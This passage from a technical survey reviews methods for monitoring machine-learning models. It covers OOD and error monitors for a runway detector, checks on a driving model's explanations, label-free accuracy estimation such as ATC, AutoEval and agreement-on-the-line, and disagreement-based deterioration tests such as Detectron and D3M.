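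Later researchers have partly taken up the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever distribution the inputs come from. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further and doubt that the usual detectors, most of which use a classifier's confidence or internal features, can find OOD inputs. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two were similar, and a detector that measured distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

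Part of their criticism is that confidence-based detectors flag ordinary images that happen to be ambiguous. This matters less to someone who wants to catch errors, because classifiers often get ambiguous images wrong and an error monitor should flag them. The dog is a problem on either view, since the classifier labels it a cat and the features look normal. Targeting errors also doesn't make them easy to detect. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that detection is quite difficult under covariate shift, partly because corrupted images of known classes become hard to tell from images of unseen ones.

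*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends rejecting some shifted inputs even when the model gets them right, because a model can be right by coincidence, as the sign classifiers sometimes were on completely hazed images. This is a fair point about single outputs, but a model that is right only by coincidence will have a high error rate when engineers test it on many images from the same conditions. If a detector were right on 97% of images in light fog, coincidence would be a poor reason to reject them all. When nobody has measured the error rate under some condition, rejecting the input is a sensible precaution, but the reason is missing evidence, not a prediction that the output is wrong.

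### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested their simple OOD detector for landing aircraft, mentioned earlier, alongside two other monitors. The deployed model was a small version of YOLOv5, a predecessor of YOLOv8, which finds the runway in an image from the approaching aircraft. Each monitor is designed to detect a different kind of problem.

The first monitor uses other sensors to check whether the system is within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which engineers have specified it should work. Here, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set limits on its angle of approach, roll, pitch and yaw. The second is the OOD monitor, which uses only the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of the image. The third looks for errors using the values in the detector's final layer. It stores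 these values from correct detections on the training images, groups them, and draws the smallest possible box around each group in the space of those values. A new detection whose values fall outside all the boxes triggers an alarm. This monitor was also built without any record of mistakes.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which were in the training data. Dario and colleagues counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too loosely or drew a box where there was no runway. That happened on 20.2% of the images. The table gives their results per 1,000 images, of which 202 had wrong outputs. The last column is calculated from their figures and shows how many errors each monitor would have caught by flagging the same number of images at random.

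| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Caught by random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| OOD inputs | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model's errors | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of the errors, and all three together caught nearly half. Dario and colleagues take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other. However, the last column shows that the first two monitors did hardly better than random flags, and on 2,212 images the small differences could be chance. Only the error monitor was clearly better, catching about twice as many errors as random flags would have. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught another 23 errors per 1,000 images but also raised another 108 false alarms. About 18% of the extra flags were real errors, the same as the share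 of errors among the images that the other two had not flagged.

The operating-conditions monitor is a poor guide to which outputs are wrong, but it is still useful for keeping the aircraft within the limits that the engineers designed and tested for. An approach at too steep an angle is outside those limits even if the detector finds the runway.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions to the same images, each at three severities: brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise. The position data stayed the same, so they left out the operating-conditions monitor. Results for four of the fifteen settings, again per 1,000 images, show how differently the other two monitors behaved.

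| Corruption | Wrong outputs | Caught by OOD monitor | False alarms, OOD monitor | Caught by error monitor | False alarms, error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strongest | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 421 | 421 | 579 | 94 | 116 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

The OOD monitor caught every error under medium defocus blur because it flagged every image, as it did in four other settings. Flagging everything may be right under the strongest noise, where the detector was wrong four times out of five. In the strongest fog, however, the detector was still right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of them. Under medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate was nearly twice that on uncorrupted images, but the monitor flagged about as many images as it did without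 corruption, presumably because this blur leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges.

The error monitor performed poorly on corrupted images. Under the strongest noise, it caught 47 of 816 errors, and the detector was right more often on the images the monitor flagged than on the ones it accepted. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the boxes the detector draws. If the noise hides the runway completely and the detector draws no box, the monitor has nothing to examine. Dario and colleagues also point out that disturbances that affect the detector also affect any monitor that depends on its internals.

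Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove plainly abnormal images, then using the error monitor on the rest. They regard the false alarms on corrupted images as acceptable because such corruption is rare. On ordinary images, however, the three monitors together rejected 39% of correct outputs, and Dario and colleagues consider the monitored system's availability too low for safety-critical use.

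### What a false alarm costs

The first three columns of the runway table correspond to what Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) called safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. The simplest way to calculate these measures is to count images, but when a simulator is available, it is better to measure what happens to the vehicle.

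Guerin and colleagues monitored both the images and the outputs of a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. The monitor checked for low contrast, a typical sign of a poor image, and for detection boxes that appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. Any alarm made the car brake at once and stay stopped. In the test scene, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers ran it 53 times with various disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

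The monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors, and it raised false alarms on only 6.5% of the images. But without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in about eight of the 53 runs, and the monitor prevented only half of those accidents. It also cut the car's driving time by 80%, because a single early false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. That figure is extreme, since real cars can slow down instead of stopping for good. Still, it shows that a per-image false-alarm rate is hard to interpret until engineers have decided what the car does after an alarm.

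### Checking a driving model's explanation

Some newer driving models also write a short explanation of their next action, which a monitor can also examine. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and gives a reason for it, such as keeping its distance because a vehicle is directly ahead. They ran it on 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean images and then with four levels of noise, two levels of fog, and images that were too dark or too bright.

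The alarm went off whenever the explanation for the degraded image differed from the one for the clean image, even by one word. An event counted as unsafe if the two planned paths differed by more than 5 metres. The formula, as written, combines the differences at all 64 points of the path, so this threshold amounts to roughly 0.6 metres at a typical point, which needn't be dangerous.

| Condition | Unsafe events | Precision (alarms that were right) | Recall (unsafe events caught) | False-alarm rate |
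|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 18.8% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 4% |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Strongest noise | 70.6% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 27% |

Precision stayed at 0.79 or above in all eight conditions, while recall fell from 0.79 under the mildest noise to between 0.60 and 0.63 under the heavier noise and fog. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that an alarm remains reliable under severe degradation but that the check misses more unsafe events. Precision held steady partly because unsafe events became more common. Random alarms would have a precision equal to the share of events that were unsafe, which rose from 0.19 under the mildest noise to 0.71 under the strongest. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common unsafe events are, fell from 0.87 to 0.68.

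Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that when the images are very poor, the language part of the model falls back on phrases common in its training data, while the planned path goes wrong. The explanations also expressed no doubt, and described the lane ahead as clear in much the same words whether the image was sharp or badly degraded.

A car could not use this check as it stands because it has no clean copy of the foggy image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing the explanations for successive frames instead, or training a small classifier to predict large deviations from the explanation alone. The classifier would be a learned monitor in the usual sense, trained on their pairs of clean and degraded images. They have tested neither proposal. The model took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on their hardware.

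### What an image-quality warning can support

A warning about the image is a reasonable basis for actions that suit the whole image. Aher suggests keeping a longer following distance, checking what the camera sees against other sensors, and handing control to the driver. The health score comes with a diagnosis, which helps because fog and dirt on the lens can both produce a score of 0.5 but call for different responses. The monitor takes only 2.3 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card, so running it all the time adds little computing time.

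Aher's monitor is a much weaker basis for accepting or rejecting a particular output. It produces a map of the unreliable parts of the image, and it can average the map inside each box a detector draws to give that detection a reliability score. This could help with a doubtful box behind a smear on the lens. But a pedestrian the detector missed gets no score, because there is no box to average over. A high score also doesn't show that an output is correct, since YOLOv5 was wrong on a fifth of the uncorrupted runway images.

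Engineers can estimate the chance of an error from image quality only by running the actual detector under each condition and counting its mistakes, as the York group did for its sign classifier. Engineers could keep Aher's twelve severity estimates and replace the hand-set weights with ones fitted to those counts. Vignetting and defocus would then lower the score only as much as they harm that detector.

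Even detecting poor visibility is hard outside the laboratory. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD. It covers an estimated 2.4 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The suspected defect is in the part of FSD that should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The regulator, quoted in CleanTechnica (2026), says this part appears to fail in conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants, both before and after an update. NHTSA (2026) told Tesla on 2 July that it had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, and asked for more information on whether FSD alerts drivers early enough for them to respond.

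## Predicting the accuracy of a whole batch from corrupted copies of a dataset

A monitor for a car's camera has to score every image because the car has to react to each one. Many other models process tables of data in bulk, and the people who run them mostly want to know whether a whole batch of outputs is good enough to use. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2020) uses corrupted copies of an older, labelled table to estimate a classifier's accuracy on such a batch. The method needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs, so it also suits a company that rents a model as a cloud service and can't look inside it.

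### From percentiles to an accuracy

Suppose a bank uses a classifier that estimates each loan applicant's probability of default and predicts "default" when that probability is above 0.5. The bank has to wait a year or more to find out who defaults, but it has 5,000 old applications with known outcomes.

The four-step recipe still applies, except that each training case is a whole table instead of a single input. Engineers write short programs that damage the old table by introducing errors common in real data, such as missing values or extreme numbers. They run the classifier on every damaged copy and record its accuracy and the percentiles of its outputs. (The 90th percentile is the score that 90% of applicants fall below.) They then train a regression model to predict the accuracy from the percentiles.

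Here are four made-up copies, in which the engineers delete the income from a growing share of applications and the classifier fills in an average income:

| Incomes deleted | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 86% |
| 40% | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 82% |
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 78% |

Accuracy falls by half a point whenever the 90th percentile falls by 0.01, so a regression on that percentile alone gives

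accuracy = 47.5 + 50 × (90th percentile)

On Monday a new batch arrives without outcomes, and its 90th percentile is 0.65. The estimated accuracy is 47.5 + 32.5, or 80%. If the bank wants at least 85%, the monitor raises an alarm.

The formula can also give a false alarm when nothing is wrong with the batch. Suppose an advertising campaign has brought in safer applicants, so the three percentiles are 0.03, 0.14 and 0.65, and the classifier is right 92% of the time. The formula still gives 80%. The median could be used to distinguish this batch from one with missing incomes, because missing incomes raise it from 0.20 to about 0.25 and safer applicants lower it to 0.14. A regression can learn this only if some of the copies contained unusually safe applicants, and an engineer thinking about broken data might not have made any.

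The Spanish bank BBVA's *PerformancePredictor*, an open-source version of the method, uses 21 percentiles, from 0 to 100 in steps of five, and replaces the straight line with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It can also compare the old table with a new batch and create corruptions that imitate the drift it finds, which should make the monitor's training data more similar to the data it is used on. According to BBVA, the method works well when only the inputs change and the engineers know in advance what changes to expect. It also sometimes worked in BBVA's experiments when the class frequencies changed, but BBVA warns that it can't detect every drop in performance.

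Monitoring a model's outputs rather than its input table avoids alarms about changes that don't affect its predictions. *Towards Automated Data Quality Management for Machine Learning*, by Rukat, Lange and colleagues, gives the example of a classifier that ignores one column. If that column drifted, an input monitor would raise an alarm even though the outputs would stay the same. The drawback of monitoring outputs is that the accuracy estimate doesn't identify the cause of a drop. The bank learns that accuracy has probably fallen to 80%, but someone still has to discover that incomes are missing.

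Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann report that the method reliably predicted performance in most of their cases. It also beat several baselines on batches with types of error not specified beforehand, and Rukat and colleagues add that training on a list of common error types is often sufficient. These results are encouraging, but a method can beat a baseline without being accurate, and the average reveals little about the minority of cases where the method failed. Redyuk, Rukat and colleagues give a more precise figure in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*. They tested an early version on three datasets with missing values, numeric outliers, swapped values and adversarial attacks, and its mean absolute error was 0.01 in most cases, or one percentage point of accuracy. However, the monitor had always been trained on the same type of error it was tested on, and they left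 unseen types and combinations of errors to future work.

### How far off the estimate may be

An estimate of 84% isn't much help if the true accuracy could be anywhere between 60% and 95%. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (Elder, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a third model, which predicts how far the monitor's estimate will be from the true accuracy.

Unlike the bank's, their monitors give each row a probability that the classifier is right, then average these probabilities over the batch. One of the four versions learns from old test rows that the researchers have relabelled "right" or "wrong", depending on whether the classifier got each one right.

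The third model needs many examples of a monitor's errors, and each example is a complete simulated deployment. Elder and colleagues take a dataset and pick one column, such as the applicant's age. They split the rows into younger and older applicants, then draw the training and test data mostly from one group and the "production" data mostly from the other. They train a classifier and a monitor, let the monitor estimate the accuracy on the production data, and compare the estimate with the true accuracy, which they know from the labels. The third model learns to predict the size of that difference. A sampling ratio sets the severity of the drift, from none to no overlap between the two sets.

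The inputs to the third model are summary measurements that don't depend on what the columns mean. The most useful ones came from small classifiers trained to tell test rows from production rows. The more easily they succeed, the less the batch resembles the monitor's training data. Because the measurements are general, a bank could train the third model in advance on public datasets. Elder and colleagues tested this on 15 public datasets, with 300 simulated deployments each, by training on 14 and testing on the fifteenth.

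A wide interval is safe but useless, so they score the intervals with a cost:

cost = α × (shortfall) + (1 − α) × (excess)

Suppose α is 0.9, the estimate is 84% and the true accuracy is 78%, so the monitor is off by 6 points. An interval of ±4 is 2 points too narrow and receives a penalty of 1.8, while an interval of ±8 is 2 points too wide and receives a penalty of 0.2.

For the monitor trained on "right" and "wrong" rows, the third model's cost was 25% lower than that of the best simpler method. It was 16% lower on a kind of drift the third model hadn't trained on, which Elder and colleagues created by choosing a row at random and removing 50 to 70% of the data, starting with the rows most or least like it. Simulated drift helped even without a third model. Rescaling an ordinary standard error to fit the simulations lowered the cost from 1.75 to 1.15, and the third model lowered it further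 to 0.97.

Both kinds of drift change only which real rows appear and how often. Elder and colleagues simulated drift because tables with enough natural drift are hard to find, so neither their training nor their tests included a column in the wrong units or a recession that makes the same applicants default more often. In such cases the estimate could be wrong, and the third model's interval could be far too narrow for the same reason.

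*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses features of the model's outputs to test directly whether accuracy on an unlabelled batch is significantly lower than the accuracy measured earlier.

### AutoEval's dataset of datasets

Deng and Zheng's *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* introduces AutoEval, which applies the same idea to images. They tested it on a digit classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on a classifier for 12 kinds of object, such as dogs and buses, trained on the photographs in the COCO dataset.

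Deng and Zheng started with labelled images that the classifier hadn't trained on. They cut out each digit or object and placed it on a random patch of another photograph. They then applied three of six transformations: automatic contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness, and horizontal or vertical shifts. Each set of random choices turned the whole collection into a new dataset with the same labels. They made 3,000 such datasets for digits and 1,600 for objects, kept some for validation, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each. The regression model uses each dataset as a single training example, with the classifier's accuracy as its label.

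The simpler of their two regression models has one input, the distance between the new dataset and the original training set. They measure this distance on the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which are a numerical description of each image. The Fréchet distance compares the means μ and the covariances Σ of these values:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one value per image, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. For example, the distance between a training set with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 and a new set with mean 5 and standard deviation 3 would be 9 + 4 = 13. Across the synthetic datasets, a larger distance nearly always meant lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. The linear model fits a straight line to these points.

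The other regression model is a small neural network. It receives the distance, the means and a compressed version of the covariances, so its prediction can depend on how the new images differ as well as how much.

Deng and Zheng tested both methods on real datasets and compared them with a simple rule that counts an output as correct if the model's confidence is above a threshold. All figures are percentages. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives extra weight to large errors.

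| Test set | True accuracy | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 | Linear model | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 43.6 | 32.9 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| **RMSE, digits** | | 18.11 | 25.59 | 9.87 | 1.46 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 88.3 | 78.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 93.3 | 87.7 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
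| **RMSE, objects** | | 1.49 | 6.96 | 8.62 | 3.04 |

The neural model did very well on digits. On objects, the 0.7 threshold did better than the neural model, as did a threshold of 0.8, which had an error of 2.28. But choosing either threshold would have required labels, and both failed badly on digits.

The object test is also less demanding than it looks, because the three true accuracies are close together. Always guessing 90% would have given an RMSE of 3.05, practically the same as the neural model's. On the digits, any constant guess would have had an RMSE of at least 19, so the digit result is much stronger evidence that AutoEval works, although it rests on only two datasets.

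Distance alone is a flawed predictor of accuracy because it increases whether the images become easier or harder. Caltech's photographs are easy to classify because they have plain backgrounds and one prominent object. They are also far from the training set, COCO, whose scenes are much busier, so the linear model predicted an accuracy of 79.8% when the true accuracy was 93.4%. The neural model came within about 4 points, and Deng and Zheng suggest that some of its training datasets also combined plain backgrounds with high accuracy.

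Deng and Zheng then altered the three object datasets with transformations absent from the training material, such as shearing the images or cutting pieces out of them. The neural model had a smaller error than the linear one on all nine altered datasets. However, all nine were still made from ordinary pictures of the same 12 kinds of object. If a batch contained entirely different classes, AutoEval would still output an accuracy, which they point out would clearly be wrong. They suggest using an OOD detector to reject such batches.

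### Choosing a confidence threshold with old labels

The threshold of 0.7 worked on objects by luck. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which chooses a threshold using only labels from the original data and needs no corrupted copies.

The skin clinic's classifier was wrong on 8% of the archived photographs, so the clinic sets the threshold at the confidence that 8% of those photographs fall below, say 0.62. In April, 15% of the photographs from the new camera have a confidence below 0.62, so ATC estimates an error rate of 15%.

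For ATC to work, the number of photographs below the threshold has to match the number the classifier gets wrong, and keep matching on the new data. They needn't be the same photographs. This is a weaker requirement than trusting the average confidence, which only works if 90% confidence means 90% accuracy. ATC also corrects for overconfidence, at least on the old data.

Garg and colleagues measured average absolute error in percentage points. These results are for the version of ATC that uses entropy (how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes) instead of the highest confidence. They first calibrated the classifier's probabilities on old data.

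| Type of shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard sets of labelled photographs. In the last row, the test data has the same classes as the training data but different kinds of examples within each class, as if a network had learned "dog" from some breeds and was tested on others. ATC was still better than average confidence there, but its error of 11 points is too large for most purposes. Its error on another dataset of this kind was 18 points.

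Garg and colleagues also used the new subgroups to test a regression on an unfamiliar kind of shift. They started with difference of confidences, a method that treats a fall in average confidence as an equal fall in accuracy, and improved it by fitting a regression to labelled datasets with corruptions and natural shifts, all with familiar subgroups. On new subgroups, the regression reduced the average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without any regression. The relation between confidence and accuracy had changed from the one in the familiar subgroups. Garg and colleagues raise the same objection to AutoEval.

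Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. ATC assumes that a shift doesn't change how confidence relates to errors, and *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that ATC can be substantially biased if it does. For example, a radar detector may give high confidence to the wrong class when the echoes differ from those in training.

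### Agreement between many models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the agreement between pairs of networks in a collection of neural networks for the same task, rather than corruptions or confidence. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, so measuring it requires no labels. Unlike the networks in some hospital monitors, these are not trained to disagree.

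For each pair of networks, Baek and colleagues plot the agreement on old data against the agreement on new data. Under many shifts, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. When they plot each network's accuracy the same way, those points also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An engineer can therefore fit the line to the agreements, which requires no new labels, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data.

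The axes need a special scale, the probit, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the old images, it gives

0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205

which is 88.6% on the ordinary scale. The true accuracy line gives 87.9%, so the error is less than a point. On a similar dataset, CIFAR-10.2, the lines are further apart, and the same calculation gives 87.6% instead of 83.6%. Baek and colleagues' full algorithm had an average error of at most 2 points on the datasets where the pattern holds.

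The method's main advantage is that engineers can check its assumption without labels. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, neither the networks' accuracies nor their agreements lie on a line. A straight line explains only 23% of the variation in the agreements, compared with more than 97% on the datasets where the method works. An engineer who plotted the agreements would see the scatter and know not to trust the estimate.

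Someone who has only one model would need to train or obtain others to use this method. Baek and colleagues used at least 150 networks for most of their datasets, although fewer may be enough. The agreement lines also match the accuracy lines only for neural networks, not for random forests and other older kinds of classifier, and Baek and colleagues can't fully explain why.

### Which methods hold up on natural shifts

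The widest recent comparison is Yu, Li and colleagues' *ODP-Bench* (2025), which covers ten methods, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. They call a method effective if its correlation is above 0.7.

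The four best methods overall were ATC, agreement-on-the-line, neighbourhood invariance and COTT. Neighbourhood invariance makes slightly altered copies of each new image and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. COTT compares the predicted classes on the new data with the true class frequencies on the old data. The last column below counts how many of the ten methods were effective.

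| Dataset and shift | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 4 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photos | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
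| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
| CheXpert, hardest patient subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. Neighbourhood invariance was effective on 15 of the 27 image datasets. When estimated and true accuracy are negatively correlated, anyone who chose a model by its estimated accuracy would tend to pick a bad one. But the label-free check from Baek and colleagues would have flagged agreement as unreliable on Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

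Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. They point out that earlier papers tested mostly on corruptions and so overstated how well the methods work. The table supports this for the weaker methods, but the best ones predict accuracy very well on some natural shifts, such as new backgrounds and newly collected photos. In Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC was more accurate on natural shifts than on corruptions. Performance seems to depend more on whether confidence or agreement still tracks accuracy than on whether the shift is natural.

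A model's confidence often stops tracking its accuracy when the model has learned a shortcut. In CelebA, one of the hardest datasets, the task is to predict whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so the models tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Blurring or darkening the photographs wouldn't prepare a monitor for this, because every corrupted copy would contain the same mix of men and women. Elder and colleagues' way of simulating drift could do better. An engineer who resampled the labelled data to include more blond men would see accuracy fall while confidence stayed high, but would first have to suspect that sex affects the model's predictions.

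ODP-Bench has limits as a guide for monitoring. It tests how well methods rank many models on one dataset, whereas an operator usually follows one model as the data change. A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, since a method can order the models perfectly while overestimating every accuracy by 20 points. Neither AutoEval nor the percentile method is among the ten methods tested, so the benchmark doesn't show how they compare with ATC.

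In the experiments of *ALSA* (2025), ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 4.6 on CIFAR-10.2, compared with 4.8 and 8.0 for average confidence. One version of ALSA's own method was off by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10.2 but 2.8 on CIFAR-10.1, while the other did about as well as ATC on both. An operator without labels would have had no obvious way to choose between the two versions.

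Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that methods which use only the deployed model's outputs inherit its biases. Their method, FRAP, adds CLIP, an outside model trained on a wide variety of images and captions. FRAP combines the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and uses the result in place of the missing label. Its average error over 18 shifted test sets was 6.53 points, only slightly better than the 6.72 of COTT, the next best method. With a different outside model, FRAP's error rose to 7.32.

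An accurate estimate can still hide the errors that matter most, such as the skin clinic's missed melanomas. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address this by calibrating confidence separately for each class. Networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and a single correction for all classes can widen this gap. Their tool, MOVAL, also estimates sensitivity, here the share of melanomas that the classifier refers. It reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. The tests concentrated on changes in how images were acquired, such as a new scanner, so they provide less evidence about new groups of patients.

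ATC is a reasonable first choice for a new monitor because it takes little compute and has been about as accurate as any other method. But labeling a few outputs can work about as well. If a classifier is 80% accurate on a batch, checking 25 randomly chosen outputs gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 points, and an average error of about 6.4 points. That is slightly lower than FRAP's average error over its 18 test sets, and it requires no assumption about the shift. The bank can't get 25 outcomes for Monday's loans by Tuesday, but the clinic could ask a dermatologist to look at 25 photographs whenever ATC's accuracy estimate falls.

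## Hospital models and the use of disagreement to detect deterioration

Engineers who train a monitor on corrupted data have to guess how the data will change. This is hard in a hospital, where patients may get older, a laboratory may replace its equipment, or a new disease may arrive. But the hospital has records of its latest patients, which already reflect the shift even though the outcomes are still missing. A monitor can use these records instead of artificial corruptions.

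*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, a monitor of this kind. It trains further classifiers that fit the old data about as well as the deployed model does but disagree with it on the new batch. If such classifiers are easy to find, the old data didn't determine the right answers for the new patients, and the deployed model's answers are partly guesses. Nguyen and colleagues presented a related method that needs less computation, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), at NeurIPS 2025 and tested it on hospital records. Both methods assess batches of patients rather than individual patients.

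### How Detectron works

Suppose a hospital model f predicts "survives" or "dies" for each patient, and this month's batch has ten patients with unknown outcomes. Detectron trains a new classifier g, of the same type as f, to minimize

Σ ℓ(g(x), y) over old patients + λ Σ ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) over new patients

The first loss, ℓ, is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when g gives a high probability to the known outcome y. The second is the disagreement loss:

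ℓ̃ = −1/(N − 1) · Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f(x)

N is the number of classes, and g_c(x) is the probability that g assigns to class c. With two classes, ℓ̃ is the cross-entropy for the class that f did not predict. If f predicts "survives" and g assigns "dies" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If g assigns it 0.1, the loss is 2.30. With more classes, the loss is smallest when g spreads all its probability evenly over the classes that f did not predict.

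Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the batch size, so here λ is 1/11. They chose this value so that fitting the old data takes priority over disagreeing with f. If g earned 1 point for each old patient it got right and 1/11 for each new patient on whom it disagreed with f, all ten disagreements would earn 10/11 of a point, less than it would earn for one old patient. As a result, g disagrees with f only where doing so barely reduces its accuracy on the old data. Training also stops early if g's performance on held-out old data falls more than 5% below f's.

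The test then goes as follows.

1. Train the first classifier to disagree with f on the ten new patients. Say it succeeds on four.
2. Train a second one on the remaining six, a third on whatever is left after that, and so on, up to five classifiers. If they succeed on another three patients between them, the disagreement rate is 7/10.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with ten held-out old patients instead of the new ones, 100 times, drawing a different ten each time. Suppose 95 of the 100 disagreement rates are 0.5 or lower.
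4. Compare. The new batch's 0.7 is above 0.5, so Detectron raises an alarm.

Step 3 is necessary because flexible classifiers can learn to disagree with f on any input. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained their classifiers for too long, the classifiers disagreed with f on nearly every image, old or new. Step 3 also fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% for a batch from an unchanged population, and the hospital can do this step in advance.

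A second version of Detectron averages the probabilities from f and the new classifiers and compares the entropy of these averages on new and old data. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend this version because it detects more shifts, but they find the plain disagreement rate easier to interpret, since it correlates well with the share of wrong outputs. Among newly collected CIFAR images, those that the first classifiers disagreed about tended to be the ones f got wrong.

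### How D3M samples alternative models

Nguyen and colleagues define post-deployment deterioration as a higher error rate on deployment data than on data like the training data:

err(f; new) > err(f; old)

Any rise in the deployed model f's error rate counts as deterioration, even from 8% to 8.1%. Measuring the error rate on new data requires labels, so the method uses a substitute condition. The condition holds if some alternative model h disagrees with f more often on new data than on old data, and both models have error rates on the old data no higher than a set limit.

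Deterioration implies this condition if the rule that assigns the labels hasn't changed and is one of the candidate models. That rule can then serve as h, because its disagreement with f is f's error rate, which has risen. But the condition doesn't imply deterioration, because h may be wrong where it disagrees with f on new patients.

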